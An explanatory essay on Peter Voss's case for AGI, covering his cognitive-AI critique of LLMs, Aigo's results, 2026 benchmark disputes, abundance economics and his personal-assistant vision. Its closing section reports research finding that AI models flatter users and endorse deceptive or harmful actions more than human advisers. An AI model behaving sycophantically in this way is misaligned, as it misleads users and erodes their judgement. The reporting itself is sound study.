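# Peter Voss's case that artificial general intelligence will bring abundance and a personal assistant for everyone

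## Who Peter Voss is and what he means by AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that could match people across the whole range of mental work, not only in one task such as chess or translation. Peter Voss, an engineer and entrepreneur who runs the company Aigo.ai in Austin, Texas, helped popularise the term and has worked toward such a machine for more than twenty years. He expects AGI to speed up science and medicine, make goods and services very cheap and give every person an assistant, and he opposes efforts to slow its development. His case depends on how he defines AGI. By his definition, the large language models (LLMs) behind today's leading AI products, which learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, can never become AGI.

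### Career

Voss began in electronics. According to *Peter Voss*, a profile by the Lifeboat Foundation, a futurist organisation, he founded a firm in 1979 to build microprocessor-controlled systems for industry. He then started a software company with a package for accounting, purchasing and other business operations. The company went public in 1987 with a staff of 400, and he sold it in 1992.

Voss described what came next in a 2026 video interview, *The Man Who Named AGI Says We're Doing AI Wrong*, part of Arcanum Ventures' series *The BOOM ROOM*, hosted by Carmelo Giuliano and Sasha Asheghi. The transcript is machine-generated, so its wording is approximate. Voss said he was proud of his software, but it failed in situations its programmers had not foreseen. He took about five years off to study intelligence, including theories of knowledge, what IQ tests measure, how children learn, and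 how human minds differ from those of animals. By the end, he had a design for a machine that would learn and reason.

Voss recalls starting his first AI company, Adaptive AI, in 2001 or 2002. Its call-centre offshoot, SmartAction, dates from 2008 according to Lifeboat Foundation and from 2009 according to Metacast's *Peter Voss, AGI Co-inventor and CEO at Aigo.ai* (2024). AGI Innovations followed in 2013 and Aigo in 2017. Voss told Boom Room that he had twice spent about five years on development before moving to a commercial phase that investors wanted. About 18 months before that interview, he put the commercial business on hold to work only on human-level AI.

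Over the same period he spent time with people interested in nanotechnology and life extension. The Lifeboat Foundation lists among his interests cryonics and Extropianism, a philosophy of overcoming human limits through technology. Voss told Boom Room that in these circles he never doubted the value of AGI, and that the only hard question was how to build it.

### The origin of the term

*Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023), which Voss wrote with Mlađan Jovanović, a researcher at Singidunum University in Belgrade, presents the term "AGI" as an attempt to revive the 1950s goal of building thinking machines. That goal proved far harder than AI's founders had expected, so the field turned to solving one problem at a time. In Voss's view, the intelligence in such "narrow" systems belongs to their engineers. His standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in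 1997 but could not play checkers.

By 2001 several researchers wanted to return to the original goal and planned a book together. In Voss's account, he, Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg worked out the title in 2002. They considered "real AI" but found it too provocative. Voss liked "general" because psychologists use the letter g for the general intelligence that IQ tests try to measure.

Goertzel remembers it a little differently. In Goertzel, *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, he writes that he and his co-editor Cassio Pennachin were unhappy with "Real AI" as the title of their 2005 book, so he emailed friends for suggestions, and Legg proposed the phrase they chose. That account doesn't mention Voss, although Goertzel has elsewhere recalled both Voss and Legg arguing from the g factor. Some years after choosing the title, Goertzel learned that Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, had already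 used the term in a 1997 article on nanotechnology and international security. Gubrud used it to mean AI systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed and can do work that would otherwise need a human mind. So Voss helped choose the label that spread, but the interview is too generous in calling him the man who named AGI.

### The test and the three requirements

Voss told Boom Room that LLMs are already intelligent in some sense, but he is interested in why human intelligence is so powerful. He uses a practical test for AGI instead of defining intelligence in the abstract. A machine qualifies if it can learn and carry out a new task as easily as a person can. His example is a new call-centre worker, who reads the manuals, listens to some calls, takes a few instructions and starts answering. The worker also knows when to look something up or fetch a supervisor. An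 AGI would have to do the same in accounting, administration or sales support.

He then names three abilities that he thinks a machine needs in order to pass.

The first is learning incrementally, in real time, from little data. A child who has never seen a giraffe can recognise one after seeing a single picture. Children also learn language and reasoning from a few million words, while an LLM needs trillions.

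The second is forming abstract concepts without help. *Concepts is All You Need* (Voss and Jovanović, 2023) describes a system that stores what it perceives as a vector, a list of measurable features. These features make up an individual ("Rover"), individuals make up a concept ("dog"), and concepts make up a wider category ("animal"). Voss thinks no animal can keep building abstractions on other abstractions, as people do to reach concepts such as honour, marriage or government.

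The third is metacognition, the ability to monitor and direct one's own thinking. Voss connects it with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, automatic thinking and the slower thinking that supervises it. People use metacognition when they check whether their last sentence was clear and rephrase it if not, or when a call-centre worker realises that she does not know the answer. Voss came to rate this ability highly while computerising a cognitive test in South Africa. He told InTechnology, chip maker Intel's podcast, that metacognition had turned out to be the best single predictor of general intelligence, though he gave no figures.

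The test concerns only what a machine can do, and the requirements are a theory of how a machine must work to pass it. A machine that passed without meeting the requirements would count against the theory.

### Why he rejects large language models

Voss likes to make his case from the name of OpenAI's GPT models, where GPT stands for "generative pre-trained transformer". Pre-training happens once, in bulk, at a cost he put at $400 million or more on InTechnology and at a billion dollars in 2026. The model is then read-only until its makers replace it. Anything new a user tells it goes into an outside database or into the context window, the limited amount of text the model can take into account at one time.

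Voss says engineers cannot simply keep training an LLM. LLMs learn by back-propagation, a procedure that adjusts the network's internal values to reduce its errors, and a network that takes in new material this way tends to lose what it knew before, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Voss told Boom Room that he had co-authored a review of more than 200 papers on attempts to make LLMs learn incrementally and had concluded that it cannot be done. On InTechnology, he said he would change his mind about the path to AGI if there were a way to train a system in bulk and then update the model itself in real time.

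Voss also criticizes how LLMs form concepts. An LLM represents words according to how they occur in text, so it can place "dog" closer to "cat" than to "puppy" because writers often mention dogs and cats together. To Voss, this shows that the model's categories come from language statistics and not from the features of real things.

His alternative, cognitive AI, starts from what human thought requires. Aigo's version stores all knowledge in a custom graph, a network of linked concepts that any new sentence can extend or correct. A system that can attach each new fact to what it already knows doesn't need to see that fact thousands of times, and Voss estimates that Aigo's system needs a million times less training data than an LLM. People can carefully select the few million words it needs. Voss told Boom Room that Aigo trains its models on a single off-the-shelf computer and can retrain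 them from scratch in minutes to an hour or two.

These low figures are for a system that has not reached adult intelligence, and Voss conceded on InTechnology that raising its intelligence will take more computing power. He also expects LLMs to supply much of the common-sense knowledge that would otherwise take thousands of person-years to teach, so part of the saving would come from the expensive training he criticises.

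### What Aigo has shown

The main published evidence for the approach is now more than three years old. Voss and Jovanović report that at the end of August 2023, Aigo's team gave three systems 419 simple statements in plain English. Some statements revised earlier ones, such as one saying that Tina, who had wanted a dog and a cat, now wanted only a cat. The team then asked 737 questions and marked the answers by what it called a reasonable human standard. Aigo, which started with a few thousand general concepts such as "person" and "red", scored 88.89%, against 35.33% for Anthropic's Claude 2 and less than 1% for OpenAI's GPT-4.

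The result bears on the first requirement, since the task was to absorb and update facts on the spot, but it is weak evidence. Aigo ran the comparison itself, although the same paper recommends that an outside party design such benchmarks to keep developers from testing what their system can already do. GPT-4 had a context window of 8,000 tokens (fragments of words), which may account for some of its failure. The paper also reports that Aigo's graph completed a million searches in 446 milliseconds, about 1,670 times faster than the commercial database Neo4j, but this measures retrieval speed, not intelligence.

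Aigo at that time was also not close to passing Voss's own test. He told Boom Room that staff put business rules into the commercial call-centre version by hand, work worth several hundred thousand dollars, because it could not read the manuals and learn the job. His team has since removed the handcrafted knowledge and now teaches the system in stages, like a small child. Half the staff are what he calls AI psychologists, who write the curriculum and the tests. Every new version goes through more than 20,000 lines of regression tests, which check that it responds at least as well as the last one. In February 2026, FUTO's *Beyond LLMs* (2026), the notice for a talk by Voss in Austin, still described the engine as a "proto-AGI" on its way to human level. Voss told Boom Room that it could reach the level of a college graduate in about 18 months if he found the funding. Aigo does not appear to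 have published a new comparison with rival systems since 2023, so there is little evidence of its recent progress beyond Voss's own account.

### The 2026 dispute over whether AGI has arrived

After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test. The society, a research association with its own journal and conference, compared Astra's results with the many tests that researchers have proposed, starting with Alan Turing's imitation game. It found evidence on several dimensions of general intelligence, no direct evaluation of others, and no generally accepted test for AGI.

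Of the results it gathered, the one closest to Voss's concerns comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, which is nearly Voss's own test. Its benchmark ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and plan. Astra's score depended heavily on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game:

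| Harness | What Astra carries forward | Best score | Cost of that run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Notes it chooses to keep | 62.7% | about $26,000 |
| Provider Adapter | Its hidden reasoning, with long histories compacted | 99.9% | about $19,000 |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* stresses how much the second setup contributed. Astra scored 96.7% in that setup even with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points above its best standard result. OpenAI had reported a similar effect with an earlier model in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed high scores for other models too: 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. It did not separate the two harnesses.

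This evidence is mixed on Voss's first requirement. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public, and Astra, with the Provider Adapter, needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. That makes it hard to maintain that an LLM cannot learn something new from little experience. But Astra kept what it learned in notes and retained reasoning while the trained model stayed unchanged, and it had already been pre-trained on an enormous scale. Voss was right that memory was a weak point. It is still unclear whether lasting learning has to happen inside the model, as he insists, or whether external memory is enough. Short games are not enough to settle this, because a worker has to keep and revise what she learns for months.

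There is partial evidence against Voss's view on abstract concepts. ARC Prize observed Astra turning unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and inventing its own shorthand to track objects and plan moves. This is a kind of abstraction, but the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which makes them very different from concepts like marriage or government.

Metacognition remains largely untested. Good play requires changing plans when a prediction fails, and in a separate setup where Astra could write code, it built a tool to check its predictions against what it saw. But the benchmark does not measure whether a model detects the limits of its knowledge and requests help.

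Voss's point about energy is still persuasive. He often compares the brain's 20 watts with 20 gigawatts for AI. That comparison is loose, because one person is set against data centres that serve a great many users, but ARC Prize offers a closer one. It estimates that the electricity a human brain uses to attempt one game costs about 0.067 cents, while Astra's full runs cost tens of thousands of dollars. It is unknown whether cognitive AI could do the same work cheaply, because ARC Prize lists no score for Aigo.

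ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, and its games are quite different from the first week of a call-centre job. Voss pictures the artificial worker using a screen, a keyboard and a mouse. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests operating a computer in that way.

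## How AGI is supposed to end scarcity

Voss uses the phrase "radical abundance" for a world in which AGI has made goods and services so cheap that people can live very well with little or no work. He gives two arguments that AGI will bring this about. The first is that a machine that can learn any office job will do it for much less than a person, so whatever that labour produces will get cheaper. The second is that the same machine can become a scientist, and a million copies of it would speed up medicine, clean energy and work on ageing. Voss usually gives each argument in a minute or two of an interview and leaves some steps out. The table separates the steps he states from those a listener has to add.

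| Argument | Step | Does Voss state it? |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | AGI can learn any desk-bound job | Yes |
| Labour | It works for far less than a person | Yes |
| Labour | Labour makes up a large part of prices | Yes |
| Labour | Competition passes the savings on to buyers | No |
| Labour | Land, energy and materials do not keep prices high | No, though he expects research to improve energy supply |
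| Labour | People who lose their wages still have an income | Yes, but he has not settled on how |
| Research | AGI can teach itself to do research, and its copies can share the work | Yes |
| Research | Science lacks intelligence more than anything else | Yes |
| Research | AGI can improve itself | Yes, without a mechanism |
| Research | Experiments and trials can keep pace | Only in part, when an interviewer asked |
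| Research | Discoveries become products that people can afford | No |

### Replacing desk work

In The Troubadour Podcast's *Exploring the Future of Artificial General Intelligence with Peter Voss*, Voss said that, artistic work aside, an employer could replace the person in any desk-bound job with a machine. He gave $10,000 as an illustrative price, which is less than many office workers earn in a year. Once one AGI had learned accounting, a second AGI accountant would cost little more than the hardware.

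He expects physical work to follow. He told Boom Room that the same "brain" could go into a robot, and that an AGI should be able to learn to drive in about 30 hours, as a person does. He thinks household robots have to wait for AGI because homes keep changing, such as when visitors come, a pipe leaks, or the family gets a new pet.

Employers would have an obvious reason to buy such a worker, but Voss thinks AGI will take a long time to spread because professions and unions will resist it to protect their position. His forecast is therefore more cautious than the phrase "radical abundance" suggests.

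### The 1-800-Flowers example

Voss's own evidence comes from the American retailer 1-800-Flowers, which needs thousands of extra customer-service staff around Valentine's Day. A few weeks after the holiday in 2024, he said in Bigeye's *Cognitive AI with Peter Voss* that Aigo had "replaced 3,000 agents" there. He said it had also improved the service, because customers did not have to wait and the system already had a record of whom they had bought presents for.

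His later account to Boom Room is narrower. He said the retailer normally hired 3,000 people for two weeks, but Aigo automated 90% of the chat support, so the company did not have to hire as many. The figures appear to come only from Voss. Even if Aigo had replaced all 3,000 hires, that would amount to 6,000 weeks of work, or about 115 full-time jobs for a year.

If Voss's account is right, software took over most of a large, repetitive job when staff were hardest to find and train. But Aigo's employees had first put the retailer's rules into the system by hand, so the system did not learn the job by itself. The example is also weak evidence about prices, because chat support is a small part of the work of delivering a bouquet, which someone still has to grow, keep cold, arrange and drive to the door. Voss did not say in any of these interviews whether customers paid less.

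1-800-Flowers has since turned to another supplier, Decagon, which sells AI agents built on models from OpenAI. According to *How 1-800-Flowers.com® delivers customer care during life’s most meaningful moments*, a customer story on Decagon's website, the retailer tried Decagon's agents against one other finalist for 45 days, through the whole peak season of its Harry & David brand. Decagon won on customer satisfaction and on the share of enquiries that its agents handled without a person. Satisfaction reached nearly 93%, at least ten points above the earlier automation. Decagon calls that automation "homegrown" and doesn't mention Aigo, so the comparison may not involve Voss's system. Voss told Boom Room that LLMs are too unreliable and expensive even for simple customer support, but by Decagon's account, one of his best-known customers now uses them for that work.

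### How far prices could fall

Suppose a product costs $100, and $60 of that pays for labour that AGI could replace. If that labour became free and nothing else changed, the product would cost $40. Better AGI workers could not lower the cost further, because there would be no labour left to save on. The price would then depend on land, energy and materials. The percentage fall in price equals labour's share of the cost multiplied by the percentage saved on labour, so halving the labour bill would lower this price by 30%.

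A supporter of Voss could answer that the other $40 also includes labour, since people mine the ore and run the power station. A full calculation would therefore include suppliers' labour wherever AGI or robots could do it. Voss also expects AGI research to bring clean energy and more efficient computers, which would lower other costs. But some of the remaining money pays for things nobody makes, such as a building site in a city, and richer buyers may bid up their price.

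A 60% fall in prices would still be a large gain, because the same income would buy two and a half times as much. But people would still need an income. Someone who used to spend a whole salary would need 40% of it to live the same way, and Voss promises a more luxurious life than that.

Buyers also get the saving only if sellers have to compete for them. Voss told Boom Room that AGI is a multi-trillion-dollar business opportunity, partly because so many companies want to replace human labour. Those trillions would have to come out of the same savings that are supposed to make goods cheap. If a single company controlled AGI and charged $50 for work that used to cost $60, the product would be only 10% cheaper. Voss wants AGI to run on ordinary computers, which could make a monopoly harder to maintain, but only if several companies knew how to build it or its owner chose to sell it cheaply.

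### Bottlenecks in a whole economy

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026) studies a similar limit for the economy as a whole. He points out that desktop computers have 100 million times more transistors than they had in the 1970s, yet the people using them are not 100 million times more productive. A computer performs a calculation almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which calculation is worth doing. Jones calls steps like this decision weak links.

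Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, turn this idea into a model. Total output Y depends on the output Yᵢ of many separate tasks:

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)), where σ < 1

The symbol σ stands for the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. A value below one means that every task is essential. If σ is one half, the formula becomes Y = 1/(1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + …). With this formula, ten tasks that each produce 10 units give a total output of 1. If machines made the output of five tasks unlimited, total output would only double. With nine unlimited tasks it would reach 10, and it would become unlimited only when machines took over the tenth. In practice the gains along the way would be larger, because freed workers could move to the remaining tasks.

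The model's history of the American economy supports Voss's case. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if the set of automated tasks in private business had stayed as it was in 1950, 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. The gain came from moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, whose productivity has grown at least three percentage points a year faster. These estimates are uncertain. Jones and Tonetti label them preliminary, and they identified which tasks had been automated by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a measurement they call "heroic".

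The model's projections depend heavily on how much AI differs from earlier machines. The American economy has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth in the model reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth speeds up until incomes become infinite around 2060. This could not literally happen, but it is the mathematical result of removing the last weak link in the model.

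Voss's AGI is closer to this extreme case, because by his definition it can learn any mental task a person can. His disagreement with Jones is therefore mostly about how soon machines could do everything, including the physical work. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) puts growth in Jones's fastest scenario at 13% by 2040, but predicts at least 30% because it expects automation to come sooner than Jones allows. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) agrees with Jones, even assuming that AI keeps improving very rapidly. Voss himself expects professions and unions to hold AGI back, which is a reason to take the slower forecasts seriously, because a job that the law reserves for a licensed person remains a weak link even when a machine could do it.

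### A million cancer researchers

Voss nearly always uses the same example for the research argument. One AGI teaches itself to become a PhD-level cancer researcher, and its owners then make a million copies. The copies work day and night, forget nothing, follow different leads and share what they find without egos getting in the way. He told The Troubadour Podcast that when he was a child people expected a cure for cancer in ten years, and that it still seems ten years away. He thinks there isn't enough intelligence to work on the problem. He listed nanotechnology, food production and cleaning up the environment to Boom Room as other problems of the same kind. On ageing, he told Bigeye that the aim should be more years of good health as well as longer life.

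He adds that AGI could improve itself, which would make it the last invention people need to make, a phrase he borrows. Jones and Tonetti's model has a similar loop, in which automation produces more ideas and those ideas produce more automation. In their simulations, this loop speeds up growth only gradually, because research has weak links too.

Experiments are the most obvious of these. The Troubadour Podcast's host asked Voss how a machine could make discoveries without testing anything in the physical world. Voss replied that an AGI could ask people to run the experiments until robots could. He also said that the research literature holds much unused knowledge because nobody has time to read and digest it all. A million AGIs reading it might well find connections that human specialists have missed, but they would still need to test those connections. If they thought of experiments faster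 than laboratories could run them, they would spend much of their time waiting.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, considers this problem in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He shares much of Voss's hope, and his "country of geniuses in a datacenter" is close to the million copies. But he asks how much extra intelligence helps when something else is in short supply. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, some data does not exist yet, and clinical trials and regulation take time. Amodei thinks that very capable AI could gradually work around many of these limits, for instance by designing better experiments, or drugs so effective that trials show it quickly. He estimates that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. This roughly tenfold acceleration would be extraordinary, but it is far less than one might expect from adding a million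 researchers.

Two results from November 2026 show why the type of problem matters. One was an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. Mathematics suits Voss's argument well because finding and checking a proof takes reasoning but no laboratory.

The other result was in biology. On November 24, 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models could design new proteins, which usually requires specialised biology models. Specialised models still helped to supply sequences and choose candidates. According to *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (UA.News, November 2026), which summarises a *Nature* news report, laboratory tests found evidence of binding across five targets, but only about 11% of the designs bound.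 That rate may be quite useful where tests are cheap, but researchers had to make the proteins to find out which ones worked. A protein that binds to its target also needs much more work before it could become a safe medicine.

Some critics reject the promise more firmly. In Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer*, Emilia Javorsky, a physician who directs the Futures Program at the Future of Life Institute, argues that the claim that superintelligence will cure cancer fails under scrutiny. The recent results make it hard to argue that more machine intelligence contributes nothing to science, but they do not settle that dispute, since neither involved treating a patient.

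They also create a difficulty for Voss, because both came from systems based on LLMs. Voss calls LLMs an "off-ramp" from the road to AGI, a term he takes from the AI researcher Yann LeCun. He told The Troubadour Podcast that an LLM is only a research tool, because a person has to tell it what to do and which data to use, whereas a real researcher pursues a goal independently. That distinction may still hold. But if such tools can already help solve famous problems, then LLMs are providing some of the benefits he expects from AGI. This makes his hopes for science look more plausible and his claim that science needs a different kind of AI look weaker.

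### Everyone wins the lottery

Voss told InTechnology that AGI would be like everybody winning the lottery, because people would have to work very little, or not at all, to afford a luxurious life. But lottery winners buy things other people have made, so if everyone won and nobody produced more, prices would rise. Voss's version works only if machines produce the extra goods.

Lottery winners often cope badly, Voss said, and he worried that people whose identity depends on their work might also struggle when they no longer need to work, or no longer can. He hopes a personal AI assistant would help them adjust.

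Research on lottery winners is more encouraging than the stories about them. For *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (2020), Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini surveyed more than 3,000 Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after the draw. Because chance decides who wins, they could compare winners of large prizes with similar players who had won little or nothing. The large winners were more satisfied with their lives, and the effect lasted more than a decade without fading. Effects on happiness and mental health were smaller. The researchers found no sign that wealth typically ruins people.

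Voss also guessed, speaking to Boom Room, that only 10% of people, or 20% at a stretch, would go on working if they didn't have to, and that the rest would gladly stop or work less. *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (Cesarini, Lindqvist, Notowidigdo and colleagues, 2017) found that Swedish lottery winners cut back modestly, with yearly earnings falling by about 1% of the prize. Most prizes were too small to live on for life, so this does not refute him, but it gives little support to the idea that most people would quit if they could.

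Neither study covers the situation that worries Voss most. A Swedish winner could keep her job, and her friends and neighbours kept theirs. With AGI, many people would lose their jobs involuntarily and at around the same time. Voss accepts that AGI will eventually automate most of what people now do. A speaker on The Troubadour Podcast also says that AGI must bring "massive, massive unemployment". The transcript confuses the speakers there, but the argument appears to be Voss's.

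### Who would get the benefits

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that people who lose their wages might receive nothing, even if production becomes cheap. They start from the "resource curse", the observation that governments with large oil revenues often neglect their citizens because they don't depend on a productive population for taxes. AGI could have the same effect almost everywhere. Once companies and states can use machines to do their work, they have less reason to educate people, pay them well or listen to them. Workers would also lose the leverage that strikes give them.

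Voss agrees that people would need some kind of income. He told Boom Room that he did not want to be quoted as a supporter of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, but that there would have to be "something like that". He also mentioned giving everybody shares in AI companies and paying them dividends, but said he had not yet found a solution that convinced him. In the meantime, he expects plenty of jobs helping other people get the benefits of AGI.

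Voss is clearer about access to the technology. He told InTechnology that everyone in the world should have a personal assistant, that it could run on a device like a smartphone, and that ChatGPT's wide availability was a promising sign. Cheap AGI on personal devices would spread its benefits more widely than AGI that only a few companies could afford to run. But owning a copy would earn people little if everyone else owned one too, because the copies would compete and drive down the price of their work. In the earlier example, the remaining $40 would go to whoever owned the land, energy and materials. Shares or public payments could pass some of that on, but Voss has not explained who would make the owners agree to this once workers had lost their bargaining power.

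## The personal assistant that everyone would own

Voss described an AI adviser for each person as early as 2005, and by 2018 he was trying to bring one to market. In a June 2018 CXOTalk interview, *Artificial General Intelligence, Conversational AI, and Blockchain*, he called it a "personal personal assistant" and invited viewers to reserve a low serial number on Aigo's website. Aigo later sold mainly to call centres, and Voss now expects AGI to deliver the assistant for everyone.

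### Three meanings of "personal"

The slogan repeats "personal" because Voss has three dictionary meanings of the word in mind. The assistant is personal property: the user owns it and all its data, whereas a "mega-corporation" owns today's assistants and runs them for its own purposes. It is also personalised, since it stays with one user permanently and learns more about them over time. Finally, it is private, so the user could share some things with a spouse, others with colleagues, and the rest with nobody. Voss repeated all three conditions on InTechnology, and the show notes for SaaS Scaled's *The 3 Waves of AI* list similar ones.

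Voss relies on ownership to make the assistant serve its user's agenda. In 2018 he planned to record each assistant's serial number with its owner's name on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to alter because many computers hold copies. Owners would also be able to teach their assistant a skill, such as helping people manage stress, and sell it in an Aigo store for a digital currency that Aigo would issue.

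A ledger that proves who owns a copy cannot show why the software recommends one hotel over another. According to the notes for the Finding Genius Podcast, Aigo's recommendations would follow the user's goals because the system is not biased toward any one corporation. But Aigo is itself a corporation, and it would write the software and its updates. To be sure, an owner would need some way to inspect the assistant, refuse an update or take the data to a competitor, and Voss offered none of these on CXOTalk.

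The other two conditions can also conflict. Tech Blog Writer (2018) describes an assistant that becomes more capable by interacting with the other people and AIs in its user's network, while everything the user tells it remains "yours, and only yours". But much of what people tell an assistant concerns someone else. If a man asks for advice about his sister's illness, his permissions don't protect her privacy.

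### Memory, profile and device

Voss's design starts with two kinds of memory. Short-term memory holds the current situation, including who is speaking, what they already know and what they want. Long-term memory keeps what the assistant learned in earlier conversations. On CXOTalk, Voss gave the example of a manager who asks for "that cash flow report" from last week. The assistant should ask whether she means the one for Argentina or Brazil. To do that, it has to find last week's work in long-term memory, recognize that two reports fit the request, and keep the request in mind until she answers.

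The system stores what it learns about a person in a profile. Voss described these profiles to InTechnology as a feature of Aigo's business product, which keeps each customer's profile completely separate. If a customer buys chocolates for a niece's birthday, the system can suggest them again next year. If the customer opts out, the company can delete the whole history, which helps it comply with European law.

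Voss contrasts this with LLMs, whose training mixes everybody's information into one statistical model. The contrast is weaker for facts users mention in conversation, because, as he says, LLM products keep those outside the model. He considers this separation a serious flaw for learning, but it helps privacy, and his own deletable profiles depend on something similar.

Each customer has a separate profile, but Voss told InTechnology that the company using the product sets the data policy and can combine information from many customers, "hopefully" after making it anonymous. His personal assistant would need to store the same kind of profile but let the user make those decisions.

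Voss considers a centralised service undesirable. If the assistant runs on a phone and the user's profile stays there, no company needs to hold that profile. But Voss also expects an AGI to use other tools, and says his own might ask ChatGPT to write a poem. A request for a birthday poem could give away a niece's name and age, so the user's permissions would have to cover what the assistant shares with other software as well as with people.

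### The diabetes coach

Voss told Bigeye that Aigo had talked to companies about a coach for people with diabetes. The coach would learn whether you are a vegetarian or love broccoli, remind you of things, and let you decide how much it bothers you. He gave no sample conversation, so the example below is invented to show how these features would work together.

Suppose a woman newly diagnosed with type 2 diabetes starts talking to the coach. She says she is a vegetarian, likes broccoli, takes a tablet with breakfast and wants at most one reminder a day. When she adds "but not at weekends", the system uses short-term memory to connect those words with the reminder rather than the broccoli. It then saves the lasting facts in her profile.

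Ten days later she asks what to cook. Her question mentions none of those facts, so the system retrieves them from long-term memory and combines them with general knowledge about food and blood sugar. It rules out chicken and suggests lentils with broccoli. If she replies that she has started eating fish, it should update her profile immediately and suggest other meals. On Monday morning it checks the time, her tablet and her limit on messages, then sends the reminder. If her husband asks what to buy for dinner, it can tell him about the lentils without revealing her blood-sugar readings.

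An ordinary phone alarm could handle the Monday reminder. Reasoning matters more on a day when she is ill and has not eaten, because some diabetes drugs can lower blood sugar dangerously when a patient skips meals. The coach would have to realise that its usual instruction may be wrong and tell her to ask a doctor or pharmacist. Voss says a real AGI needs this metacognition.

It is also unclear whether she would own this coach. On CXOTalk, Voss listed diabetes management among the products for businesses, separately from the assistant for consumers. A health insurer that paid for the coach might want to know whether she takes her tablets.

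Nestoras Mathioudakis and colleagues tested something similar in *An AI-Powered Lifestyle Intervention vs Human Coaching in the Diabetes Prevention Program* (2025), a trial of 368 overweight adults with prediabetes, meaning blood sugar above normal but below the level for diabetes. Half were referred to programmes with human coaches. The others got a digital scale and an app that sent personalised messages about weight, activity and food. After a year, 31.7% of the app group and 31.9% of the human-coached group had reached the targets for weight, activity or blood sugar. A larger share of the app group started their programme, 93.4% compared with 82.7%.

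This is good evidence for personalised reminders, although it is about preventing diabetes rather than managing it. The app did about as well as human coaches without anything close to AGI, so the result does not show that coaching needs cognitive AI.

### Whether it would make people think better

Voss told InTechnology that people are not particularly good at rational thinking, which he called "an evolutionary afterthought". A machine could do better because its makers can teach it to think critically and avoid logical fallacies.

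The assistant might also help its user reason well, as Voss had argued much earlier, in a lecture in Florida in December 2005. In the published version, Voss (2006), he says that people often behave badly because they don't think through the consequences, and that an AGI would help them think ahead. It could "whisper in our ear" when someone is about to lose their temper and ask whether that is really a smart thing to do. He considers honesty and integrity by-products of rationality, so he expects better reasoning to make people more moral. In the same lecture, he predicted that AGI would arrive in three to six years.

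The idea comes from his interest in ethics. According to the Lifeboat Foundation, Voss has worked on a rational approach to ethics and is mainly sympathetic to Objectivism, Ayn Rand's philosophy of reason and self-interest. He calls his goal "Optimal Living", a life as long and as good as possible. The foundation also lists a recording called *Increased Intelligence, Improved Life* and an article called *Improved Intelligence Yields Improved Morality*. In a 2014 interview with Danaylov (2014), in *Peter Voss [Part 2]*, he returned to whether higher intelligence can make people moral. He has long held this belief, but in the 2005 lecture he admitted that he had not explored AGI's effect on morality "to a great degree".

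Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, dispute the link between intelligence and morality. They draw on the orthogonality thesis, the idea that an artificial agent can become more intelligent without becoming more moral. In 2005, Voss himself asked whether AGIs would be "moral amplifiers" that make good people better and bad people worse. He thought an AGI without a mind of its own would be more frightening than one with a mind of its own, because it would be only as moral as its user.

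That creates a problem for an assistant that serves its user's agenda. If it helps a fraudster, it makes him more dangerous, and if it refuses or tries to change his mind, it is following some standard other than his agenda. Voss could say that the assistant should put a person's long-term goals ahead of passing impulses. That works for a man who wants to stay married and is about to shout at his wife, but not for a fraudster who has thought carefully about his goals.

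The assistant has to tell even well-meaning users things they don't want to hear. *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024) offers evidence that this can work. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo. The model responded to the evidence each person gave, and belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, an effect that was still present two months later. But the researchers had told the model to argue against the belief, and an assistant that people choose for themselves may behave differently.

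In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues studied what happens when AI models flatter their users. The 11 models they tested endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did, including when those actions involved deception or other harm. The researchers also ran experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives. Participants who got flattering answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated those answers as better and trusted the AI that gave them more.

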